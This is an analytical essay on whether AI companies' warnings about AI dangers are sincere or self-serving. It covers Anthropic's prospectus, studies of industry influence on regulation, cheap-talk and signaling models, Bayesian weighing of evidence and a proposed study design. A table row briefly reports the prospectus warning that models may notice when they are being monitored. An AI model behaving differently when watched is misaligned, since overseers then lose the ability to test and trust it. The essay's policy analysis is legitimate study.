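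Amodei's opinion of a slowdown also changed. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But between 2023 and 2026, as the models improved, Anthropic also went from trailing OpenAI to leading it, so the timing fits his explanation and his critics' equally well. By contrast, Musk supported a pause both in 2023, when his company had no model and stood to gain, and in 2026, when it was behind and might have lost by it.

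### What the warnings cost

Alexander's claim that a plot would be foolish depends partly on what the warnings cost, and 2026 brought several costs.

The June export-control order kept Anthropic's two best models off the market for 19 days. Anthropic had been saying that Mythos needed restricted access, which may have made it easier for officials to treat its models as dangerous. But these warnings probably don't fully explain the order. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious administration, and OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

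In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and could force changes to its models. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so the incidents probably did more to prompt the inquiry than the speeches did.

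The clearest downside of the warnings for the companies was a lawsuit. On November 12, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a California court to block further development of the most advanced models, quoting executives' statements that the technology could threaten humanity. The defendants also include Google, Meta and SpaceX, so Meta, which has warned far less than Anthropic, may face restrictions because of other companies' warnings.

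These setbacks are evidence against a clever plot, but they do not rule out one that went wrong. They do not show what the executives expected when they gave the warnings, which is what matters. Company strategies can turn out badly, as when Philip Morris got a stricter tobacco law than it had wanted.

In November, Anthropic said it would voluntarily delay pretraining, the first long stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. The gap is consistent with his position, since a company that slows down alone loses ground, while a law would slow its competitors too. But a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would also propose a short voluntary wait and a longer legal one.

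### What investors were told

Investors can sue a company that leaves an important danger out of its prospectus, but an executive who leaves one out of a speech rarely risks a lawsuit. A prospectus is therefore a useful check on public warnings, though it is better at discouraging companies from omitting dangers than from exaggerating them.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus (28%) describe risks. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages, at most 15%. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's. But the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400 words, so a long section does not by itself mean that a product is unusually dangerous.

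The content is more revealing than the length, so the table compares Amodei's two essays with the prospectus. It draws on Ortutay for the published prospectus and on The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) for a September draft.

| Subject | Amodei's essays | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the danger | Serious, but the right choices can make the risks "very small" | Possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
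| Speed | Developers must slow the pace at which they improve models | Anthropic has to keep releasing models to stay competitive |
| Ability to control models | Depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and test them | Models may advance too fast for adequate safeguards, and may notice that someone is monitoring them |
| Whether safety pays | Responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers | The return on safety spending is unclear |

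In every row the prospectus is gloomier or more commercial than the essays. Investors can sue over a prospectus, but companies seldom get into trouble for warning them too much, so Anthropic's lawyers had little reason to soften the language even if Amodei was exaggerating the danger to impress investors. They also had a reason to keep extinction in. As The State of AI pointed out before the filing, a prospectus that played it down would have had a serving Anthropic researcher, Hubinger, publicly contradicting it. Anthropic could hardly have left extinction out, so including it is weak evidence that the company believes the warning.

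The last row is more informative. Amodei tells the public that competition can reward safety, while Anthropic told investors that it could not be sure of a return on the money. These statements are compatible, but someone who read only the essays would be more confident that the market will make companies careful.

The prospectus also contains advertising. In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders write that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers", which supports Burke's report that the companies present themselves as cautious leaders. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the risk factors also include the Pentagon, which Amodei left out of his September list of dangers. They include Amodei's own reputation too, which means that Anthropic's lawyers think his public statements can cost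 shareholders money.

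## What the counting studies show

The evidence from the disputes over licensing, SB 1047 and chips consists of a few companies' letters and speeches, and a critic could choose different examples. Researchers have studied industry influence more systematically by coding news articles, interviews, public comments and technical documents. Their results help test the claim that warnings about extinction have been the industry's main way of avoiding regulation.

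### The arguments companies use

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 "capture mechanisms" and looked for them in 100 news articles. Seven experts had met weekly for ten months to discuss reports of corporate influence. The mechanisms range from lobbying and hiring former officials to ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do.

The study described in the University of Edinburgh press summary *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* used 100 articles, 75 of them from coverage of four events: the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers searched Google News, which returned 24,629 results, and kept only Reuters articles because an earlier comparison of news sites had rated Reuters the most reliable. They then sampled 75 of the 181 that seemed relevant. The other 25 came from articles the researchers had shared with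 each other. The press summary wrongly says that all 100 came from coverage of the four events.

Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44 and on none for the other 35. They discussed every disagreement and settled on 249 instances, so another team could easily reach a different total. The choice of articles also mattered a great deal. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but only 2 of the 75 from Reuters.

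Carpenter's standard for capture requires evidence that an industry moved policy away from the public interest, so the 249 instances are not 249 cases of capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency therefore goes further than their data.

The coders also recorded the arguments that companies and officials used to justify weak oversight. They found such arguments in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 groups, none of which was about extinction. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). The national interest, which includes the "AI race", came third, and competitiveness fourth (12).

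This is evidence against Kayser-Bril's claim that emphasizing existential risk was the industry's most successful strategy. The Reuters articles begin in October 2023, just before Britain hosted a summit on the dangers of the most advanced models and while negotiators were settling the AI Act. If companies had mainly used extinction to argue for weaker rules, the coders should have found that argument often.

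But the study could have missed some of these warnings. The researchers kept only headlines that contained at least one of 17 terms, including "OpenAI", "summit" and "policy" but not "risk", "safety" or "extinction". The sample also starts four months after the extinction statement, so it leaves out the spring when the statement would have begun to influence legislators. And the coders were looking for arguments against rules, while a company that warns of extinction usually asks for them. The coders could still have classed such a warning as "ethics washing", a mechanism that covers posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action.

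Wei and colleagues heard similar arguments from AI policy experts in 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts named each one.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
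| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power or jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to executives' prestige or technical reputation | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage through sponsorship, events and personal ties | 7 |
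| Donations and gifts | Giving officials money, or favors such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

These numbers reflect what a small group of experts noticed, not how often companies used each channel. The experts were also given a prepared list, which probably led them to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves. Some answers are out of date. Experts named donations in only four interviews, but the interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future's super PACs existed.

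Agenda-setting is the channel of influence most closely related to which risks get emphasized. According to Wei and colleagues, companies told officials that the United States had to win an arms race with China, that AI developers were too important to interfere with, that safety conflicts with innovation, and that open-source models drive economic growth. The former congressional staffer added that companies like to argue over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics.

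The two studies used different sources, and both found that companies resisting regulation relied mainly on arguments about economics and national rivalry. Companies could still have used talk of extinction to change which AI dangers legislators discussed, but neither study measured that directly.

### Does industry overwhelm officials with information?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which well-funded participants send an agency so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in public comments on AI by counting the sources each comment cited.

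The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were less than two pages long, most of them from individuals. They also removed duplicates and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model extract each citation and the sentence it supported, with separate instructions and a few examples each for links, footnotes and reference lists. To check the model's work, they marked the citations in 101 comments by hand.

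The model found 90% of the sentences with citations, 82% of the links, and 81% of the footnotes and references that had been marked by hand in the comments. About a fifth of what it extracted was wrong. These errors would distort the comparison only if they were more common for some kinds of commenter than for others.

The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They used fixed rules where possible and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for many of the rest. They kept only the classifications that Claude rated high-confidence, about half, and classified the others by hand. They checked 623 of the classifications they kept, and 620 were correct.

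Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers adjusted for length. The table shows their ratios and the number of citations these imply for a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with business | Implied citations in a typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society organizations | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Governments | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
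| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups are too small to tell from chance. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. This is why Tran and colleagues doubt that comments alone lead to information capture. They also think the figures are inconsistent with industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy. But they count all businesses together, and the companies that ask for more evidence may not be the ones that cite little research.

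Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Companies may leave the detailed argument to their trade associations, in which case the figure for businesses understates how much evidence industry as a whole supplies.

About half of the comments from businesses cited the businesses' own work, which was not reliably different from the share for other groups. Across all groups, 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organizations and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of self-citations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints (papers that have not yet passed peer review), compared with 39% for universities.

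Citations are also an imperfect measure of information. A company can describe its own test results at length without citing anything, and an agency may find that more useful than ten references. Citation counts also miss what a company leaves out. Information overload came up in only one of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, but information management, which often means withholding information, came up in nine. One example was OpenAI's decision to publish much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Officials might therefore depend on companies because they know too little, and the comments would not show this.

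Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups cite many kinds of source, which the researchers believe leaves more policy options open. This is generous, since a campaign group can cite laws, studies and news articles that all support the same conclusion. The study did not record which policies the comments supported or examine the dangers they mentioned, so it shows a lot about how companies argue but little about which risks they emphasize.

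### Dangers that receive little attention

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) think the industry has overlooked two dangers of relying heavily on AI assistants. One is deskilling, in which people lose abilities such as critical thinking because they let AI do the work. The other is addiction, meaning emotional attachment to an assistant or dependence on it.

A keyword search covered the technical reports and model documentation of seven model families from 2022 to 2025: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek's models. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, and cybersecurity and weapons received more attention in the last two years. Deskilling, addiction and mental health received far less attention.

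The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. In 2025 these conferences published about 18,000 papers, more than 2,000 of them on AI safety. Only 10 dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. Over the whole period, two papers dealt with addiction and none with deskilling.

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that this neglect matters because more than a billion people already use generative AI, including for life advice and companionship. They review studies that link heavy reliance on it to cognitive decline, and that link addiction to it with factors such as loneliness and flattery by the assistant. Among other remedies, they propose encouraging users to disengage, which companies have no obvious economic reason to do. This fits the expectation that companies say little about a danger when the remedy would reduce their sales.

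Commercial interest is not the only explanation. A tester can often recognize hate speech in a single answer, while dependence may develop over months of conversations. Chalkidis and Søgaard mention this difficulty, along with legal requirements, companies' incentives, researchers' preference for problems where they expect quick progress, and industry's influence over academic research. They say this list relies heavily on their own perception. The near silence at conferences also shows that the neglect extends beyond companies, although many academics depend on industry money.

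The conference figures cannot show how many papers there ought to be, because that depends on how common and serious the harms are. The search of company documents does not distinguish between a passing mention, a test and a plan to reduce a risk. It also did not cover loss of control, so its results cannot show whether companies give that risk too much attention.

### Safety work as an argument against rules

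Companies can also use the safety work they do publicize to argue against being regulated. Yew and Judge (2025) make this case in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, using documents and examples rather than counts. They build on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how the designers of file-sharing networks used code to avoid copyright law. They argue that safety methods can also influence future law, much as lobbying does.

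In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that such software was critical to innovation, and the final Act exempted many open-source systems. "Open source" has no agreed meaning in AI, so companies can promote definitions that suit them. Meta calls its Llama models open source, though critics dispute the label, and might qualify for lighter rules without making the disclosures the term traditionally implies.

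Companies describe their evaluations, which test what a model can do, as rigorous when they promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies say the science is too young. Anthropic, in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think these two descriptions reinforce each other, because the tests make voluntary promises look sufficient while the need for more research delays the law.

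Yew and Judge's last example is alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In some methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, AI systems judge the answers of other AI systems. Yew and Judge worry that companies' emphasis on automation hides the many people who still label data and test models, and that it could make it harder to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

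The paper states that these methods are not necessarily ineffective at protecting people. A test for biological weapons can be a good test and also help a company argue against a law. The paper is therefore not evidence that safety research is a pretence.

The argument about evaluations is weaker than it first appears, because a test may be reliable enough to justify extra caution at one company but too unsettled for a legislature to write into law. Voluntary safety plans also did not prevent legislation in California, where SB 53 made them compulsory for the largest developers. But an executive at a US think tank had told Wei and colleagues that these voluntary policies "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 supports that claim because it left the standards to the companies.

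### The comparison these studies do not make

None of the five studies compares what a company said about AI's dangers before and after its market position changed. The table shows how close each one comes to making this comparison.

| Study | Follows named companies over time | Records how they earn money |
|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | No; compares news coverage in three periods | No |
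| Wei and colleagues | No; interviews from two months | No |
| Tran and colleagues | No; compares types of commenter | Only whether the commenter is a business |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Yes, from 2022 to 2025 | No |
| Yew and Judge | No; selected examples | No |

Chalkidis and Søgaard come closest, since they have records for each company by year and could add its market position. Wilfley and colleagues' yearly word counts for OpenAI span the company's first sales, but because they cover only one company, they cannot be used to separate the effect of having a product from that of anything else that happened in those years.

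A better study would begin with companies whose business changed on a known date. For example, OpenAI first sold access to a model in June 2020, and Meta released Muse Spark without its weights in April 2026. Researchers would code several years of each company's statements from before and after that date, using one scale for every document, as Supran and Oreskes did for ExxonMobil. They would also code statements from companies whose business did not change. If every company started talking more about weapons after a more capable model came out, researchers would know that a change of business was not the cause.

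Researchers have only a few companies to study, and those companies choose when to change their business. For example, Meta's executives might have stopped publishing powerful models because they had become more worried about them. The company's warnings and its market position would then have changed together, and researchers would need internal documents to find out which came first.

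## How to tell a sincere safety argument from a strategic one

Arguments about AI companies' warnings often confuse three questions: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the danger is real, and whether the proposed remedy would do more good than harm. In 2019 OpenAI was probably sincere about the dangers of GPT-2, but it found no strong evidence of misuse, and withholding the full model did little to protect readers. DuPont's motives for giving up CFCs were mixed at best, but the ozone layer was thinning, and the international limits DuPont endorsed applied to the chemicals responsible.

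Someone who judges a claim solely by its origin commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy (*Genetic Fallacy*, 2018). *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who supports a position on gun control only because a study indicates she would lose otherwise. Her motive does not make the position wrong. If the position had cost her campaign money, people might admire her courage, but that would not make it right. Admirers of an outspoken AI executive can therefore commit the fallacy as easily as the executive's critics.

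Klement adds that a belief's origin matters when it shows how reliable the belief is. Someone who saw the cat on the mat in good light is probably right that it is there. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but its conclusions are sometimes true by luck. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the method that produced it is wrong more often than right, and such methods are rare. A critic who proves that a company invented a warning for profit therefore removes one reason to believe in the danger but gives no reason to disbelieve in it.

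### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most public warnings are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether or not they are true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. A biased sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The more similar the two parties' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn.

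*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a simple model that also fits AI. Suppose a danger could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, and a company wants them stricter by 0.1 because strict rules burden its rivals. The company can then credibly send only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The legislator responds with the midpoint of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the company would like rules of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. A finer scale would fail because the company would exaggerate. If the company wanted rules stricter by 0.25 or more, no message would be credible, and the legislator should ignore what it says.

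In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. If the seller says nothing, the chance of a sale is one half. If the seller says which good is better, the chance rises to two thirds and the buyer also gains. The buyer can trust the comparison because the seller earns the same from either good. A company that benefits from general alarm about AI might likewise be honest about which danger is worse, but only if it earned the same from every remedy, which AI companies rarely do. For instance, controls on misuse suit a seller of closed models, while measures against overuse would reduce its sales.

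Actions can be more informative than words. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asked how an employer could learn from education which applicants were productive, even if education taught them nothing. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education would leave a less productive applicant with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would earn without it, so they don't get it. A more productive applicant would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they do.

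An expensive act is evidence of sincerity only if it is more worthwhile for a sincere speaker than for a strategic one. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action cost the same whether the company feared catastrophe or wanted rules that burden its competitors, so the spending doesn't distinguish the two motives. A long delay to a finished model would be a better signal, because a company that expects the model to be dangerous loses less by waiting than one that privately thinks it is safe.

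CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists four ways to make a signal costly. A speaker can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, pay up front, accept costs that continue into the future, or pay now for something that may earn the money back. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in its own research is a public promise of the first kind, so its value depends on whether anyone would notice and punish a breach. Admitting outside evaluators is a continuing cost, because the company has to keep giving them access.

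*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between models in which people can lie freely and models in which they can withhold information but not lie. Most statements fall somewhere between these extremes. A conference speech is near the first, and a prospectus is closer to the second because investors can sue if it misleads them.

### Weighing a warning with numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change an opinion:

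posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the prior odds are the odds that a speaker is sincere before one considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the speaker is sincere, divided by its probability if the speaker is strategic. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

A warning that serves the speaker's interests is almost no evidence of whether the speaker is sincere. Suppose a company that sells closed models warns about open ones, and we initially think it is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If a sincere company would give this warning with probability 0.8 and a strategic one with probability 0.9, the warning lowers the chance that the company is sincere only from 50% to 47%.

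A sincere company might say something that would hurt its business with probability 0.3, and a strategic one with probability 0.05. Such a statement is then six times as likely to come from a sincere company, so it moves even odds of sincerity to six to one, or about 86%.

This result is fragile because it depends on the small 0.05 figure. If strategic companies learned that the public trusts such statements, they might make them with probability 0.15, and the ratio would fall to 2. Even with the original ratio of 6, someone who remembers the tobacco industry and starts at odds of one to four would reach only 1.5 to one. One can multiply ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so an executive who makes the same admission in two speeches has not moved the odds to 36 to one.

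A speaker's bad motives do not refute a warning. Suppose a candid expert would warn with probability 0.7 if a danger were serious and 0.3 if it were not. The expert's warning multiplies the odds of serious danger by about 2.3. A strategic speaker who would warn with probability 0.9 either way leaves the odds unchanged. If we learn that a speaker is strategic, we should therefore return to the odds we had before the warning, and no lower.

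### Seven tests and how each can fail

**Did the belief come before the interest?** People can't change what they said years ago, so an old record is harder to fake than a new speech. Dana's *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest* describes an experiment that gives another reason to use this test. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a real lawsuit and predicted what a neutral judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did, even though the predictions were secret and accurate ones earned money. Participants who learned their role only after reading the evidence made predictions closer to a neutral person's and settled more often.

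Amodei passes this test, since he was discussing the danger in 2013. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company that Alexander says is worth $3 billion, also dismissed the fear of extinction long before he had that company. They cannot both be right about the danger, so holding a belief early does not prove it correct. Nor is it evidence for a remedy that the speaker proposed much later.

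One test of sincerity is whether the speaker gave something up to make the argument. The clearest examples are employees who gave up shares to leave OpenAI or Anthropic and speak freely. For companies, the test often fails because the loss is tiny compared with their value, or because they expect to earn it back. It also matters whether the speaker expected the loss. CSET notes that a signal can harm its sender by accident, and the companies that Public Citizen sued over their executives' warnings had probably not planned on a lawsuit.

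One test of sincerity is whether the statement went against the speaker's interest. American courts use a version of this test when they admit some secondhand statements as evidence. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers a remark so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it.

Courts have also dealt with two ways to misuse the idea that statements against the speaker's interest are more credible. One is to credit a concession that helps the speaker avoid a larger loss. An evidence textbook on vLex explains that admitting a $500 debt is normally against a person's interest, but not if the other side claims $1,000. Philip Morris was in much the same position when it accepted a special tobacco law to avoid a possible ban. The other misuse is to treat one honest admission as evidence that everything said around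 it is honest too. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court required courts to judge each remark separately. By that standard, Anthropic's 2024 proposal to accept liability is not evidence that the threshold in its 2026 bill is sincere.

Comparing a company's private statements with its public ones exposed the cigarette makers and ExxonMobil, but this test requires internal documents, which outsiders rarely have. A match is also weaker evidence than a mismatch, because people who have convinced themselves of something convenient will repeat it in private.

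One test of sincerity is whether the proposed remedy fits the danger and binds the company proposing it. OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-3 no longer applied once stronger open models existed. A rule with a fixed cost can formally bind every company and still favor the leader. But a company that refuses to slow down alone may still be sincere, since less careful rivals might overtake it, and sincere people also propose bad remedies.

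One test is whether a company's emphasis on a risk changes when its market position does. A company that starts warning about a danger just as the warning becomes profitable deserves suspicion. However, AI models usually change over the same period, so the company may have learned something new. A consistent message proves little if the company's commercial interest was also constant, as it was for the cigarette makers who denied for decades that smoking was harmful.

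**Do people with nothing to gain agree?** This is the most useful test of whether the danger is real, but financial ties can be hard to see. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2025) compared comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with companies' charitable grants, which are legal but hard to trace. A recent grant made a nonprofit 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor, according to Chicago Booth's summary. The nonprofits' comments also resembled their donors', and agencies' discussions of final rules were closer to a company's comments when its grantees had commented too.

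Bertrand and colleagues conclude in a working paper that companies use grants to get nonprofits to send officials favorable comments. Companies also tend to fund groups that already agree with them, but the effect of the grants remained large after the researchers accounted for shared areas of interest. Officials who hear the same opinion from a company and an apparently independent nonprofit may therefore be hearing only the company's view. Musk's foundation was likewise the main funder of the institute that published the 2023 pause letter.

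### Sincere belief that interest has shaped

A speaker may also believe a warning partly because it is convenient, which is called motivated reasoning. The arithmetic so far leaves this out because it includes only sincere and strategic speakers.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can drop a partisan view when they are paid to be accurate. In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each side. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth. Agents earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of a $14 million estimate by eight accounting and finance professors.

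Sellers' agents privately put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents paid a fixed fee regardless of the price were not reliably less biased than the others. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors'.

Someone comparing these agents' private and public statements would have found them fairly consistent, and both biased. The experiment used small prizes and participants with an average age of 24, so it cannot show how strongly an executive's views would shift. The effect was smaller among professional auditors, who approved a company's questionable accounts in 29% of cases when they imagined working for the company and 21% when they imagined working for an outside investor.

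The next table adds shaped belief to the illustrative figures. It starts each explanation at a probability of one third and applies each piece of evidence separately.

| Evidence | Probability if belief is independent of interest | If interest shaped the belief | If the speaker is strategic | Resulting chances, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that suits the speaker | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 31%, 35%, 35% |
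| Private papers that agree with public words | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43%, 43%, 14% |
| A sacrifice that a liar would avoid | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 44%, 44%, 11% |
| A warning against the speaker's interest | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67%, 22%, 11% |

Private papers that match a speaker's public warnings, or sacrifices made because of them, make it much less likely that the warnings are strategic. They don't show whether the speaker formed the belief independently or was influenced by commercial interest, since the belief is sincere in both cases. A warning that goes against the speaker's interest is better evidence of independence, because people whose interests have influenced their views rarely reach conclusions that hurt them. It also helps if the speaker held the belief before having the interest. If the speaker meets neither condition, the best check is to ask people without the interest to examine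 the same evidence.

Asking speakers whether they are biased is nearly useless. Dana reports a study in which 61% of medical residents said drug promotions did not influence them, but only 16% said the same of other doctors. Teaching people about bias mostly helped them notice it in their opponents. The same problem affects the companies' critics, including investors who are certain that everyone else's safety arguments are self-serving.

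### The tests applied to the cases

In the table, "yes" means the evidence favors sincerity, "no" means it does not, "mixed" means it points both ways, and "?" means there is too little public evidence to judge. These are judgments, and another reader would change some of them.

| Speaker and argument | Belief came first | Paid a price | Against interest | Private words agree | Remedy fits and binds speaker | Message held when business changed | Disinterested people agree |
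|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers: harm is unproven | No | No | No | No | No | ? | No |
| ExxonMobil: climate science is unsettled | No | No | No | No | No | ? | No |
| Philip Morris: the FDA should regulate cigarettes | No | Mixed | No | No | Mixed | No | Mixed |
| DuPont: CFCs must go | No | Mixed | No | Mixed | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI: published weights invite misuse | Yes | No | No | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
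| Meta: open models are safer | ? | No | No | Mixed | Mixed | No | Mixed |
| Altman: license powerful models | Yes | No | Mixed | ? | Mixed | ? | Mixed |
| Musk: pause or regulate AI | Yes | No | Mixed | ? | Mixed | Yes | Mixed |
| Anthropic: pass state safety laws | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | ? | Mixed | ? | Mixed |
| Andreessen Horowitz: avoid state rules on models | ? | Mixed | No | ? | No | ? | Mixed |
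| OpenAI: China's progress justifies lighter rules | No | No | No | ? | No | ? | Mixed |
| Anthropic: tighten chip controls | ? | No | No | ? | Mixed | ? | Mixed |
| Nvidia: sell chips to China | ? | No | No | ? | No | ? | Mixed |
| Amodei: slow the frontier | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

No company or executive in the table made a clear statement against its own interest. The closest candidates, such as Anthropic's offer of liability and Musk's support for SB 1047, had possible commercial benefits or required little sacrifice. Companies also tended to ask for the mildest version of a rule that seemed likely, from Philip Morris's tobacco bill to Anthropic's requests on SB 1047.

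DuPont fails three of the six tests of sincerity, yet dismissing its warning about CFCs would have been a serious mistake.

The older cases and the AI cases differ most in the evidence available. Courts and journalists obtained internal papers from the cigarette makers and Exxon, but half of the rows have no useful private record. AI leaders who warn of catastrophe also tend to have held their views before they had companies to protect, unlike the cigarette makers, oil companies or DuPont. They are therefore less likely to have simply invented their concerns, though commercial interest may since have shaped which remedies they find reasonable.

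The column on disinterested people differs for another reason. Outsiders eventually agreed about smoking, warming and ozone, but they still disagree about most of the AI arguments, often because they accept the danger but not the proposed remedy. Learning more about executives' motives would not settle those disagreements.

### A study with about ten companies

Researchers who compare companies' statements before and after a change of business should publish their predictions, coding rules and statistical methods before they look at the documents. This practice, called pre-registration, would stop them from choosing whichever comparison supported their suspicions.

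Researchers would collect every AI policy submission from about ten companies, including developers, chipmakers and investors. For each one, coders would record which dangers it names from a fixed list, how many words it gives them, what remedy it proposes and whom that remedy would burden. The fixed list would also show which dangers a company leaves out. Coders would work without seeing company names or dates where possible, although a phrase like "our open models" would often identify the company.

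Tran and colleagues show how to check such coding. Before using an AI model to extract citations, four people marked the same 153 passages and measured how often they agreed beyond chance. Their agreement was 0.71 out of 1 on where each passage began and ended, and 1 on its type. Deciding whether a paragraph is really about loss of control would be harder, so researchers should expect lower scores and report them. They should also compare companies answering the same request for comments, since a question about chips will produce more mentions of China.

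Researchers would predict how each change in a company's business should affect its warnings. Meta is especially useful because it changed twice in 2026, away from open weights in April and back in August. If commercial interest drives its emphasis, its warnings about published weights should have increased in the spring and decreased in the autumn. Suppose these warnings went from 2% to 8% of Meta's words after April, while those of companies whose business stayed the same went from 5% to 7%. The change associated with Meta's new position would be (8 − 2) − (7 − 5) = 4 percentage points. Researchers would also track warnings about a danger unrelated to open weights, which should not have changed.

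Ten companies is a very small sample, however many documents they write. If only one changed its business, it would have a one in ten chance of showing the largest shift by luck alone, which is too high for the usual 5% standard. If two changed, the chance that they would show the two largest shifts by luck is one in 45, or 2.2%, and if three changed, the chance that they would show the three largest is one in 120. These figures also assume that the companies that changed were picked at random, which they were not.

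Many start-ups have moved between open and closed models, so including smaller companies would give researchers enough cases for ordinary statistics on openness and warnings about misuse. This would help less with warnings about extinction, which small companies seldom mention. For the few developers at the frontier, it would be more honest to publish each company's full timeline and say in advance what would count against the commercial explanation, such as Meta's warnings rising no faster than other companies' in the spring of 2026.
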